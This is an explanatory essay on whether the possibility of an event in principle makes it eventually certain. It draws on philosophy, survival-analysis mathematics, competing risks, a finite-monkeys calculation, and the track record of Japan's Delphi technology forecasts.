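# From possible in principle to bound to happen: how the argument has fared in technology forecasting

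## What is the argument from "possible" to "eventual"?

The argument from "possible" to "eventual" is that an event will happen sooner or later because it breaks no law of nature and there is plenty of time for it to happen. People have applied it to space travel, nuclear war, fusion power and thinking machines, often in a sentence or two and without spelling out the steps.

In *The Future Isn't What It Used to Be* (1970), a talk at the California Institute of Technology, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke set aside two developments that would make any other forecast meaningless, contact with intelligent extraterrestrials and the building of ultra-intelligent machines. "They're both going to happen, but nobody knows when," he said. He thought contact might come tomorrow or not for a thousand years, and that the machines would probably arrive by 2001. Clarke had begun by saying that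 he would not try to predict which technological futures would come about, so he apparently did not count these two as ordinary predictions. No ultra-intelligent machine existed in 2001, so his date was wrong, but no amount of waiting can refute the claim that such machines are "going to happen", because it has no deadline.

Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The event is possible in principle: no law of logic or physics forbids it, whatever the cost or difficulty.
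2. There is a very long time ahead in which it could happen.
3. Whatever is possible in principle happens at some time, if there is long enough for it.
4. So the event is eventual: it will happen at some time, though nobody can give the date.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Physics can often settle whether an event is possible in principle, and few people deny that the future may be long. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mostly on line 3, the step from possibility to occurrence, which people tend to leave out. Clarke did not defend that step in the talk.

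Different kinds of event could support the step from "possible" to "eventual" in different ways. In the invention version of the argument, the event is a technology that people try to build. Knowledge accumulates as they try, and a failed attempt often makes the next one more likely to succeed. In the accident version, the event is a disaster that people try to avoid. It will still happen eventually if each year carries some hazard (the chance that the event happens in that year if it has not happened before) and that hazard does not shrink too fast over time. The reasons an event might never happen also differ. People can lose interest in an invention or find something cheaper, and they can get better at preventing accidents. So even if inventors have usually managed to build what was possible, that is no evidence that a nuclear war is certain.

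Clarke's machines belong to the invention version. Contact with extraterrestrials fits neither version well, since it depends on whether anyone exists within reach. If nobody does, contact will never happen, however long we wait. Calling contact "possible" may mean only that nobody knows it to be impossible, which is a much weaker starting point than a result from physics.

### Four senses of "possible"

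Even without that complication, the word has at least four senses in these debates:

- Logical possibility requires only that the description of an event contain no contradiction.
- Physical possibility requires that no law of nature rule the event out.
- Technical possibility requires that somebody know how to bring the event about with equipment that engineers can build.
- Economic possibility requires that the result be worth its cost to someone able to pay.

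Calling something "possible in principle" means only that logic and physics allow it, which leaves a lot open. Turning lead into gold, for example, is possible in principle. The idea involves no contradiction, and although chemistry cannot turn one element into another, removing three protons from a lead nucleus, which has 82, leaves a gold nucleus, which has 79.

Physicists have turned lead into gold. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other sometimes lose protons. According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, the collider's four main experiments created about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. These weighed 29 picograms (trillionths of a gram) in total and broke apart almost immediately on hitting the machine. The next run nearly doubled the amount, which was still trillions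 of times too little for a piece of jewellery. Making gold this way is therefore logically and physically possible, and technically possible in a limited sense, but far from economically viable.

Making gold from other elements may not always be uneconomic, though, since costs and technology can change even though the laws of physics don't. Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025), in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, proposed lining a fusion reactor with mercury. A fast neutron would knock a neutron out of a mercury-198 nucleus, leaving mercury-197, which decays within days into stable gold. Their simulations gave about two tonnes of gold a year per gigawatt of heat, which they estimate could double the plant's revenue. *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (2026) extends the idea to cleaning up mercury waste, though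 natural mercury yields only about a third as much gold as mercury enriched to 90% mercury-198. Both proposals depend on a working fusion power plant, which nobody has built, and on the gold price holding up under the new supply.

An argument can go wrong by changing the meaning of "possible" halfway. For example, someone might reason that making gold is possible, that people sooner or later do whatever is possible, and that the gold mines will therefore close. The first claim is true if "possible" means physically possible. The second is plausible only if it means something like "feasible and worth the money", since people do not usually persist in things that ruin them, so no single meaning supports both claims.

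The outcome can shift in the same way. The prediction "people will make gold" has come true in the collider, but the alchemists hoped to get rich by making gold, and the collider has not brought that any closer.

### The principle of plenitude and the Third Way

The inference from possibility to occurrence is far older than technology forecasting. Philosophers call it the principle of plenitude, a name that the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy gave it in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). In *Kant on "The Great Chain of Being"*, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka distinguished a crude form, that everything possible happens in the long run, from a guarded form, that no possibility stays unfulfilled through an infinity of time. The guarded form requires infinite time, which no forecast covers.

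Ancient philosophers found the idea natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999) describes a "temporal frequency" model of possibility in their work, which defines the necessary as what is always the case, the impossible as what is never the case, and the possible as what is at least sometimes the case.

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle accepted the principle. Lovejoy thought that Plato did and Aristotle did not. Hintikka thought nearly the opposite, and argued in *Aristotelian Infinity* that Aristotle accepted and used the principle in some form. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle reasoned that a capacity never exercised in all eternity is not a capacity. But he also attacked contemporaries who held that only what actually happens is possible, and in *On Interpretation* he gave the example of a cloak that could be cut up but will wear out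 first. One way to reconcile these passages is to apply the principle to kinds of things rather than individual things, since some cloaks do get cut up even though this one never will. On that reading, the principle is of little use to a forecaster, who wants to know about one civilisation on one planet.

Diodorus Cronus, a logician who died around 284 BC, argued that anything possible either is true or will be true. His Master Argument drew this conclusion from two premises: every truth about the past is necessary, and nothing impossible follows from something possible.

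Hintikka remarked that the principle equates what is possible with what happens, so a person can keep it true either by believing that a great many things happen or by counting few things as possible. Diodorus counted few things as possible. In his view, something that never happens was never possible, so nobody can establish that it is possible in advance just by checking it against the laws of nature. Modern users of the argument count everything that no law of physics forbids as possible, and then expect all of it to happen. The ancient tradition gives little support to that combination. Aristotle did not distinguish logical from physical possibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and on Hintikka's account late medieval thinkers lost faith in the principle as they came to admit more possibilities than Aristotle's physics allowed.

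In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas used this kind of step in the Third Way, one of his five proofs of God's existence. He argued that whatever can fail to exist does at some time fail to exist. If everything were like that, there would once have been a time when nothing existed. Nothing comes from nothing, so there would be nothing now. But something does exist, so there must be at least one thing that cannot fail to exist.

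The opening step is the principle of plenitude applied to non-existence, which Immanuel Kant rejected in his 1770 dissertation. According to Hintikka, Kant thought that people who accept it mistake a condition of human knowledge for a condition on things themselves. Kant later returned to a form of the principle limited to possible experience, and warned against treating the consistency of a concept as the real possibility of a thing.

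Suppose, however, that each thing does fail to exist at some time. It still does not follow that there is a time at which everything fails to exist. With E(x, t) for "x exists at time t", the inference runs

∀x ∃t ¬E(x, t), therefore ∃t ∀x ¬E(x, t),

and swapping the order of "every" and "some" in this way is a fallacy. Every nurse in a hospital sleeps at some time, yet with a sensible rota there is never a moment when all of them are asleep. The same gap opens in the accident version whenever a disaster needs several safeguards to fail together. That each safeguard will fail one day does not show that all of them will ever be down at once. To get that far, one needs a claim about probabilities, for example that the failures are independent and that the chance of a joint failure does not dwindle over the years.

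### Clarke, Deutsch and Bostrom

Three modern authors have given the argument, or something close to it, its best-known wording. All three attached conditions.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which *Quotes* (2025) reproduces in long extracts, Clarke wrote that "anything that is theoretically possible will be achieved in practice," whatever the technical difficulties, "if it is desired greatly enough." He drew this lesson from rocketry. After the Second World War, a missile able to carry an atomic bomb between continents would have had to weigh about 200 tons. The Pentagon largely gave up on long-range rockets for almost half a decade for that reason, but Soviet engineers went ahead and built such a missile.

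The condition about desire is important, but it is also the weak point, because without an independent measure of desire, one can blame any failure on people not having wanted the thing enough. Clarke also said he was concerned "with what, not with when", and he warned that many of the book's ideas contradict one another. Perfect communication, for example, would remove much of the reason to travel, and effortless travel would remove much of the reason to communicate. In a 1999 foreword he admitted that he had never imagined people would reach the Moon and then abandon it. He thought the timing of their return depended as much on politics and economics as on technology. The three "laws" for which the book is famous, set out in the SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, are about how to tell the possible from the impossible, and none of them is a claim that the possible will occur.

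*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that any physical transformation "not forbidden by laws of nature is achievable, given the right knowledge". This is easy to misread as a claim that every such transformation will eventually happen. Deutsch (2012), *Constructor Theory*, gives the reasoning. Suppose that no law forbids a transformation, but that some obstacle would block it no matter what anyone came to know. Then the statement that the obstacle is insuperable would itself express a law of nature, and the transformation would be forbidden after all. So no such obstacle can exist. There can be obstacles that Deutsch calls "parochial", meaning a lack of knowledge or wealth, and the theory doesn't guarantee that anyone will overcome them. He counts a task as possible even if nobody ever performs it, which contradicts Diodorus.

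Deutsch also uses the example of a car to show that time alone is not enough. The random motion of molecules does assemble a car from its components at some minute rate, but the components rust much faster, so without a factory a car is overwhelmingly unlikely ever to appear. His claim is about what people could do. To conclude that they will do it, one must also assume that somebody will acquire the knowledge and choose to use it.

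In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will come to have "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By "possible" he meant consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The words "important basic" narrow the claim further, so that it presumably covers the ability to move people quickly between cities but not any particular vehicle for doing so.

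Bostrom thought the conjecture plausible because even a neglected capability may be reached. Research on something else may open an indirect route to it, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He did not present this as a proof. He wrote that the conjecture would be false if some possible technology were so hard to develop that it stayed out of reach even after indefinitely long effort, or if an important capability depended on a technology that people could develop but never did, even though research in general continued. Having a capability also does not mean that anyone will use it. Whether people might stop developing technology, so that the conjecture's opening condition fails, is a separate question.

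These qualifications get lost as people repeat the idea. One example is *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. According to its public edit history, an early version kept Bostrom's phrase about important basic capabilities, but a later edit replaced it with all possible technological capabilities "allowed by the laws of physics" and inserted the word "eventually". The March 2023 wording keeps the condition that development must not cease, but it still lacks the limit to important basic capabilities and doesn't mention material constraints. A single pointless feat that physics allows but nobody ever masters would refute the forum's version but not Bostrom's.

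In a shorter essay with the same title and year, Bostrom relied on time more directly. He asked people who doubt that certain difficult technologies will ever arrive whether they really meant not in fifty years, not in two hundred, and not even in ten thousand. The argument again assumes that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, a disaster that ends intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruins its prospects. This condition brings the invention version and the accident version into conflict, because extinction is also possible in principle and could also happen within ten thousand years. Anyone who thinks that everything possible is eventual must expect both the extinction and the inventions. Both can happen only if the inventions come first, and the laws of physics do not determine the order.

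## When does enough time make a possible event certain?

An event may never happen even if it remains possible in every future year. Whether it is certain to happen eventually depends on how the yearly hazard changes over time.

### The survival formula

Call the hazard in the first year h₁, in the second year h₂, and so on. For the event not to happen in n years, the first year must pass without it, then the second, and so on up to the nth. Each hazard already assumes that the event has not happened before, so the chances of a quiet year simply multiply:

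S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

If the hazard is 10% in the first year and 20% in the second, the chance that the event happens in neither year is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Statisticians call S(n) the survival function, because the subject grew out of the study of deaths. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) traces it back to a life table that John Graunt drew up in 1662.

If every hazard is below 1, S(n) falls to zero exactly when the hazards add up to infinity. The proof has two halves:

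- Suppose the hazards add up to infinity. The number 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), so S(n) is never larger than e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)). As the sum in the exponent grows without limit, this falls to zero and takes S(n) with it.
- Suppose instead that the sum is finite. Then after some year, all the remaining hazards together come to less than one half. The chance that the event happens in any of those later years cannot exceed the sum of their hazards, so there is a better than even chance of escaping it in all of them. Only finitely many years come before that point, and each leaves some chance of escape. Multiplying these chances together gives a number above zero, so the event may never happen.

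Textbooks mostly treat time as continuous. The hazard is then a rate, not a probability, as *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) points out. The survival function is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the cumulative hazard to date. The rate and the probability are close when both are low, so a 1% chance each year corresponds to a rate of 0.01005 a year. The condition for certainty also carries over. In Rodríguez's *Survival Models*, a chapter of lecture notes from Princeton, an event is "bound to occur" only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit. *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) states that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

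"Certain" here means that the probability is 1, which is slightly weaker than logical necessity. Someone who tosses a fair coin forever will get heads at some point with probability 1, but an endless run of tails is still logically possible.

### What independence contributes

The condition resembles the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which Émile Borel and Francesco Cantelli stated early in the twentieth century. The lemmas concern an endless list of events, such as "a flood happens in year n". The first lemma is that if the events' probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of them happen. The second is that if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen.

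Under the first lemma, an event with a finite sum can still happen, since "finitely many" can be one or twenty. The second lemma needs independence because it uses plain probabilities rather than hazards. For example, suppose a single coin toss today decides whether there is a flood every year (heads) or never (tails). The probability of a flood is one half in every year, so the sum is infinite, yet there is a 50% chance that no flood ever comes. The hazard is one half in the first year but zero in every later year, because a dry first year means that the coin landed tails. The hazards therefore add up to one half, and the formula correctly gives a 50% chance of no flood.

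So the survival formula does not need independence. Biró and Curbelo (2020), in *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel–Cantelli Lemma*, prove the general result by adapting an argument of F. Thomas Bruss. They write the chance that the event has not happened yet as a product of conditional probabilities, and show that this product reaches zero exactly when the conditional probabilities of the event add up to infinity. Independence simplifies the calculation. If the years are independent, the event's absence so far doesn't change its probability in the coming year, so you can use the plain probability for that year as its hazard.

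Critics of "sooner or later" arguments often object to the assumption of independence. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) argues that the human interactions behind nuclear war are "more like loaded dice" than coin flips. On this view, war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. Such dependence is a good reason not to multiply the same number over and over, but it doesn't by itself remove the certainty. However each year's risk depends on the past, war is still certain eventually if that risk never falls below one in a million. War is less than certain only if the risk falls fast enough for the sum over all years to be finite. The essay quotes an example of this from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of war is 1% this year and people cut it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the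 total for all time is about 5%.

Independence does not make a possible event certain either. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives the example of someone who keeps important data on several hard drives that fail independently. Suppose each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any given year, and the owner replaces the dead drives every year and adds one more. The chance of losing every copy is then 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. These hazards add up to 1, and multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives a 29% chance that the data last forever, even though every drive is certain to fail eventually.

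Adding a drive every year would get expensive, but the owner can do with far fewer. If the owner starts with one drive and adds two each time the age of the archive doubles, the archive needs only 19 drives in year 1,000, and the hazards still have a finite sum. The owner does have to keep adding drives, because with any fixed number the yearly chance of losing everything stays constant, and the archive is certain to be lost eventually.

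### Four hazards that start near 1%

The table compares hazards that look alike at the start, to show how much the later years matter. For each hazard, it gives the chance that the event has happened by a given time.

| Hazard | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 39.5% | 63.4% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1% at first, then 2% lower each year than the year before | 27.3% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
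| 1/(t + 100) in year t | 33.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| 30% chance of zero, 70% chance of 1% every year | 27.6% | 44.4% | 69.5% | 70% |

People who say that something must happen sooner or later usually have a constant hazard in mind, meaning that the event has the same chance of happening every year. If that chance is 1%, the probability that the event doesn't happen in 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability that it does is about 63%. The average wait is 100 years, though half of all waits end within 69. The expected wait doesn't get shorter as time passes, so someone who has already waited 500 years can still expect to wait another 100.

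Even when the hazard is constant, it is easy to get the numbers wrong. A 1% chance of nuclear war in each 40-year period compounds to about 87% after 8,000 years (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), not the 99% given in an argument described in The Strategist. Reaching 99% would take more than 18,000 years. A bigger problem is that few real hazards stay constant. Rodríguez calls the constant-hazard model the simplest possible and "probably too simple to be useful in applications in its own right".

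**A steadily falling hazard.** Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 2% of its value each year, to 0.98%, then about 0.96%, and so on. It never reaches zero, so the event remains possible in every year. But the hazards add up to only 0.01/0.02, or one half, and the chance that the event ever happens is about 39%. The first century contributes about 35 percentage points of that, and all later years together add about four.

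*Survival Strategies* converts an endless future with shrinking risk into "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level of risk that would be equally dangerous. By this measure, living for ever with this hazard is about as risky as living for 50 years with a constant 1% risk.

This case is a counterexample to Hellman's *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, which treats disaster as certain even if its probability "varies with time". In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) worked out the general result for a risk that falls by a constant proportion.

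**A hazard that falls more slowly.** Suppose that the hazard in year t is 1/(t + 100). It starts at just under 1%, drops to 0.5% in year 100 and reaches 0.1% in year 900. The chance of getting through year t is (t + 99)/(t + 100), so the survival formula becomes

S(n) = 100/101 × 101/102 × 102/103 × … × (n + 99)/(n + 100) = 100/(n + 100),

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. This does fall to zero, so the event is certain. But it takes 100 years to reach 50%, 900 years to reach 90%, and 9,900 years to reach 99%.

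The event is certain to happen, but the average wait is infinite. The average is the sum, over all years, of the probability that the event has not yet happened, and 100/100 + 100/101 + 100/102 + … grows without limit. Very long waits are rare, but not rare enough to keep the average finite. The probability that the event has still not happened after 99,900 years is one in a thousand. An argument that something will eventually happen may therefore give almost no indication of when to expect it.

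A hazard of this kind can come from ignorance alone. Suppose the true hazard is constant but unknown, and a forecaster spreads belief over all values between 0 and 1, with most of the weight on small ones. Each year without the event is evidence for a low value, so the forecaster's estimate falls even though the true hazard stays the same. If belief in a value p is proportional to (1 − p)⁹⁹, the estimate for year t is 1/(t + 100). Some forecasters have used the same form for the arrival of human-level AI.

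**A hazard that may be zero.** The forecaster in the last example assumed that the hazard was above zero. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that it is exactly zero. Then the event has at most a 70% chance of ever happening, however long the future is and however high the hazard might otherwise be. If the hazard would otherwise be a constant 1%, the chance over an unlimited future is exactly 70%.

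The longer the event goes without happening, the more likely a zero hazard becomes. Its probability rises from 30% at the start to 54% after 100 years without the event and about 98% after 500. Over the same periods, the forecaster's estimate of the hazard for the coming year falls from 0.7% to 0.46% and then to 0.015%. These estimates have a finite sum, so the survival formula gives the same 70% chance that the event ever happens.

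*Is there a cap on longevity?* mentions the statistical term "cure fraction" for the probability that an event never happens. Rodríguez gives the example of marriage, since some people never marry. He notes that if an event hasn't happened yet, we may be unable to tell whether it ever will.

An event can be possible in principle and still have a hazard of exactly zero. For example, the laws of nature may allow a machine that nobody will ever want to pay for. And if "possible" means only that nobody has shown the event to be impossible, as with Clarke's contact with extraterrestrials, it seems hard to deny a substantial chance that the hazard is zero.

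Past data can do little to show which of these hazards applies. Under the last three, the chance that the event happens within 50 years is 27%, 33% and 28%, but the chance that it ever happens is 39%, 100% and 70%. Whether a hazard adds up to a finite total over all time depends entirely on its values in the distant future. Any claim that an event is certain in the long run therefore needs a theory of how the hazard will behave far in the future, however long the record of years without the event.

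### When something else happens first

So far this section has considered only waits that end with the event happening, but a wait can also end with an outcome that rules out the event for good. Extinction, for example, would end all invention. It is an absorbing state, meaning one that is never left once entered.

Suppose there are two possible outcomes, A and B, and whichever happens first makes the other impossible. In each year before either happens, A has a 0.1% chance and B has a 0.9% chance. Without the other, either would be certain to happen eventually, because its yearly chance is constant. But the chance that one of them happens is 1% a year, and A accounts for a tenth of that. A therefore has only a 10% chance of ever happening, and B has a 90% chance.

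Medical statisticians call these competing risks. For constant hazards λ₁ and λ₂, Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the probability that the first outcome has happened by time t as

λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) × (1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)).

With unlimited time, the second factor goes to 1 and leaves the ratio λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). One of the two outcomes is then certain to happen, but the extra time doesn't change the odds between them. If both hazards were ten times smaller, the wait would be ten times longer on average and the split would still be 10 to 90.

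This fits the infinite-sum condition, although at first it seems to break it. The 0.1% applies only while neither outcome has happened. The hazard in the survival formula is the chance of the first outcome given only that it has not happened yet, so it also covers histories in which the second outcome already has. After a century, those histories are common enough to lower the hazard from 0.1% to about 0.04%. The hazard keeps falling, and its sum is finite.

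Reducing one risk therefore makes others more likely in the end. Koller and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary drug trial. Without treatment, the disease has a hazard of 1 and all other causes of death have a combined hazard of 0.5, so the disease eventually kills two thirds of the patients. One treatment halves only the hazard of the disease. Patients live longer, but the share who die of other causes rises from a third to a half. A second treatment instead cuts the hazard of the disease by 40% and that of the other causes by 20%. The share who die of other causes still rises, from 33% to 40%, even though the hazard of those causes is lower at every moment.

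Researchers often overlook competing outcomes. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 clinical studies from leading journals, all involving patients for whom competing outcomes mattered, and found a problem of this kind in 35. The most common problem was the use of a standard method that treats patients who died of something else as if researchers had merely lost track of them, which overstates how many patients the disease will eventually reach. It is the same mistake to argue that a technology must arrive because its hazard never goes away, without accounting for events that could permanently end the search for it.

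One event can block another without being blocked by it. Extinction would prevent every later invention, but most inventions would not prevent extinction. If an invention has a hazard of 0.1% a year and extinction a constant 0.9%, the invention has only a 10% chance of ever arriving, while extinction is certain whether or not the invention comes first. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture avoids this problem by assuming that development does not effectively cease. That assumption can matter a lot, since in this example there is a 90% chance that extinction ends development before the invention arrives.

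### Monkeys with a deadline

The best-known example of time turning a possibility into a certainty is the monkey that types at random for ever and so produces the complete works of Shakespeare. The result is correct because there are infinitely many independent attempts, each with the same tiny chance of success, and those chances add up to infinity.

Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, asked what happens if the monkeys have to finish before the universe runs down. They assumed a keyboard with 30 keys, each equally likely at every press. Their typists are chimpanzees who press one key per second, day and night, for a working life of a billion seconds, or a little over 30 years. About 200,000 chimpanzees are alive today, and the calculation keeps the population at that size for 10¹⁰⁰ years, until the heat death of the universe, when no usable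 energy remains. This gives about 6.4 × 10¹⁰³ working lives. (The calculation ignores food supplies.)

A text of L characters is one of 30^L equally likely strings, so a chimpanzee needs about 30^L keystrokes on average to produce it. The chance of failure after N keystrokes is roughly e^(−N/30^L), which is the survival function for a constant hazard. The results depend very heavily on the length of the text:

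- "Bananas", with 7 characters, takes about 22 billion keystrokes on average. A single chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing it in a lifetime, and today's whole population would almost certainly manage it.
- "I chimp, therefore I am", with 23 characters, is out of reach for today's chimpanzees, whose chance is about 2 in 10²⁰. Over the remaining life of the universe it is almost certain.
- The children's book *Curious George*, at around 1,800 words, has a chance of about 6.4 in 10¹⁵⁰⁴³ of ever appearing.
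- For the works of Shakespeare, at 884,647 words, the chance is about 6.4 in 10⁷⁴⁴⁸²⁵⁴.

The assumptions are rough, but this hardly affects the result. If every chimpanzee typed a billion times faster, the last exponent would go from 7,448,254 to 7,448,245. Under the original assumptions, the longest text with a reasonable chance of appearing is about 76 characters, roughly one line of print, and each extra character makes success about 30 times less likely.

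Woodcock told CNN that the infinite version is true but "has no relevance to our own universe", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Could Never Randomly Type the Complete Works of Shakespeare, Study Finds*. That is fair for Shakespeare, but other arguments from long stretches of time can still work in a finite universe. The survival formula can be used to calculate how much time is enough. For low annual hazards, the chance of an event reaches 95% once the hazards add up to about 3, and 99% once they add up to about 4.6. At a constant hazard of 1% a year, reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 years. At one in a million a year, it takes about three million years, which is finite but far longer than any human institution has lasted.

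The monkeys are also a poor model of invention because they don't learn from failed attempts, so a page with one wrong letter brings them no closer to a correct one. Shakespeare could keep the good lines and fix the rest, and he wrote his works in a couple of decades. The calculation counts against the idea that blind chance will eventually produce everything, but it doesn't show how quickly people will succeed at something they are trying to do.

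### Which premise each case removes

The argument that a possible event will eventually happen needs four premises: the event's true hazard (its chance of happening in a given period if it hasn't happened yet) is above zero, the hazards add up to infinity over time, nothing makes the event impossible first, and the time available is long enough for that hazard.

- The constant 1% hazard satisfies all four, and the event is nearly certain within 500 years.
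- The hazard that falls by 2% a year removes the infinite sum. The event stays possible for ever but has only a 39% chance of happening.
- The hazard of 1/(t + 100) keeps the infinite sum and so the certainty. What it removes is a further assumption, that a certain event has a finite expected date.
- The 30% chance of a zero hazard removes the assurance that the true hazard is above zero, and caps the total at 70%.
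- The competing outcomes remove the premise that the event stays open until it happens, which leaves the less likely one with 10%.
- The finite monkeys remove the premise of enough time. Their hazard is constant and above zero, but the universe ends long before it adds up to anything.

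## How many forecasts of possible technologies came true?

The record of past forecasts is the closest thing to a measurement of the chance that a technology will arrive in a given year, which nobody can work out from the laws of physics. Experts listed technologies that they expected, and decades later other experts checked which ones existed. The share that had arrived ranges from under a fifth to about 70%, depending largely on how strict the judges were.

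### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has the longest unbroken record of technology forecasts. Roughly every five years since 1971, it has asked a few thousand experts what science and technology will bring over the next thirty years. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reported what had become of the forecasts in the first five surveys. Yokoo worked at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government institute that has run the surveys since the fifth.

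The surveys use the Delphi method, developed by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Respondents fill in a questionnaire on their own, saying how important each "topic" is, such as an HIV vaccine, and when they expect it. The organisers then send everyone the combined results and ask the same questions again. Some people move towards the majority, so the answers converge. The published forecast is the median year in the second round.

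Because respondents answer separately, rank and authority have little influence on them. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024) acknowledges that minority opinions get buried, which is a drawback because a minority may be the first to see a breakthrough coming. The second round can also change the dates. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* found that the second round of the tenth survey made the forecasts later for around 20% of topics.

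The first survey, in 1971, had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents. The fifth, in 1992, had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents. In 2009, twelve expert panels graded all 4,320 topics from the five surveys as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. They did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A topic that respondents had expected in 1985 and that arrived in 2005 therefore counted as a success. The exercise tested whether topics were realised at all by 2009, which is closer to testing whether they are eventually realised than a test of dates would be.

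The panels judged that about 70% of the topics had come true fully or in part. Older surveys had a higher share of topics that had fully come true, but the share that had not come true even in part, roughly 30%, did not shrink with time. Yokoo concluded that these topics either cannot be achieved within a few decades or no longer serve a purpose.

Topics in the environment, safety, health and the life sciences had high rates of full or partial success, and information technology had a high rate of full success, but transport and energy did badly. Topics that respondents expected soon came true more often than those they expected late, and topics they rated unimportant came true less often, so the experts' judgments evidently had some predictive value.

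The experts were also too pessimistic about some topics. In the fifth survey, respondents expected 46 life-science topics to arrive only after 2010, but 29 of these had arrived at least in part by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early. Respondents in the sixth survey also failed to foresee how soon mammals would be cloned. They expected the cloning of livestock in 2015, and they answered just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Respondents in 1971, however, had expected cloning from body cells by 2000. Yokoo (2010) concluded in *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, the Japanese original of the article, that the 1971 date meant little more than that about half the experts thought cloning possible in the long run.

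### Full and partial success

The 70% depends heavily on the middle grade, "partially realised", which covers topics that had come about only in part and topics that had come true on one reading but not on another. In *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) separated the grades each survey received about 20 years after it took place.

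| Survey | Year of evaluation | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighted by the number of topics in each survey, 18% of forecasts were fully realised after about 20 years, 53% were partially realised and 29% were not realised. By 2009, when the oldest forecasts were 38 years old, the unrealised share was still about 30%. Different panels judged the forecasts, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Yokoo's finding that the unrealised share did not shrink.

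The fall in full successes from 28% to 10% may overstate the decline in accuracy. The Institute for Future Engineering points out that later surveys contained more topics about the widespread use of a technology (27% of the fifth survey, against 19% of the first). Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often settled on "partially realised". The full successes from the fifth survey were also all on topics that respondents had rated as important, whereas many of the important topics in the first survey had failed.

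Still, the middle grade could be very generous. The 2009 panels identified 13 topics from the fifth survey that had arrived more than five years early, but all were only partial successes. One was a forecast that human efforts would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. The planet was warming in 2009, so it is unclear what had been achieved early.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) reached a similar total. About 70% of the 1,596 topics it covered had come true at least in part. These included 1,065 topics from the seventh survey (2001), 384 that appeared only in the sixth (1997), and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had graded as unrealised. Researchers looked for press releases and news reports about each topic, asked NISTEP's network of experts about the unclear cases, and had specialists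 check the grades.

Including those 147 earlier failures makes the figure slightly harder to compare with the first one. Depending on how many of them have since come true, the share for the sixth and seventh surveys alone would be between 67% and 77%. NISTEP also published its own report on how topics had fared after 20 years, Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023).

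### Why the other topics failed

The 2009 panels also gave a reason for each failure, choosing from five. Yokoo lists examples, with the years in which respondents had expected them:

- Technical difficulty: an HIV vaccine (2003), and industrial products that use room-temperature superconductors (2008).
- Cost: selective mining of minerals from the deep sea (2006).
- Social problems: disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste (2009).
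- Low need: electronic newspapers that subscribers would receive as a scrambled broadcast signal (2001).
- A better alternative: car navigation with an optical-fibre gyrocompass (2004).

Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, and it accounted for more than 75% of the failures in medicine and health. Cost mattered just as much in some fields, including energy, transport, space and the oceans, and was sometimes the leading reason. Social problems and low need were more prominent in the first two surveys, which had more topics with a social side.

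A technical failure may mean that the technology is hard to build, or that it is impossible. In 2009 nobody knew whether any material superconducts at room temperature, so that miss is not a clear case of something possible that failed to happen. Cost, social problems and low need are better evidence against the step from "possible" to "eventual", because they can block a technology even if engineers know how to build it. Clarke's condition about desire would excuse all of these failures, but it would also make the forecast one about what people will want.

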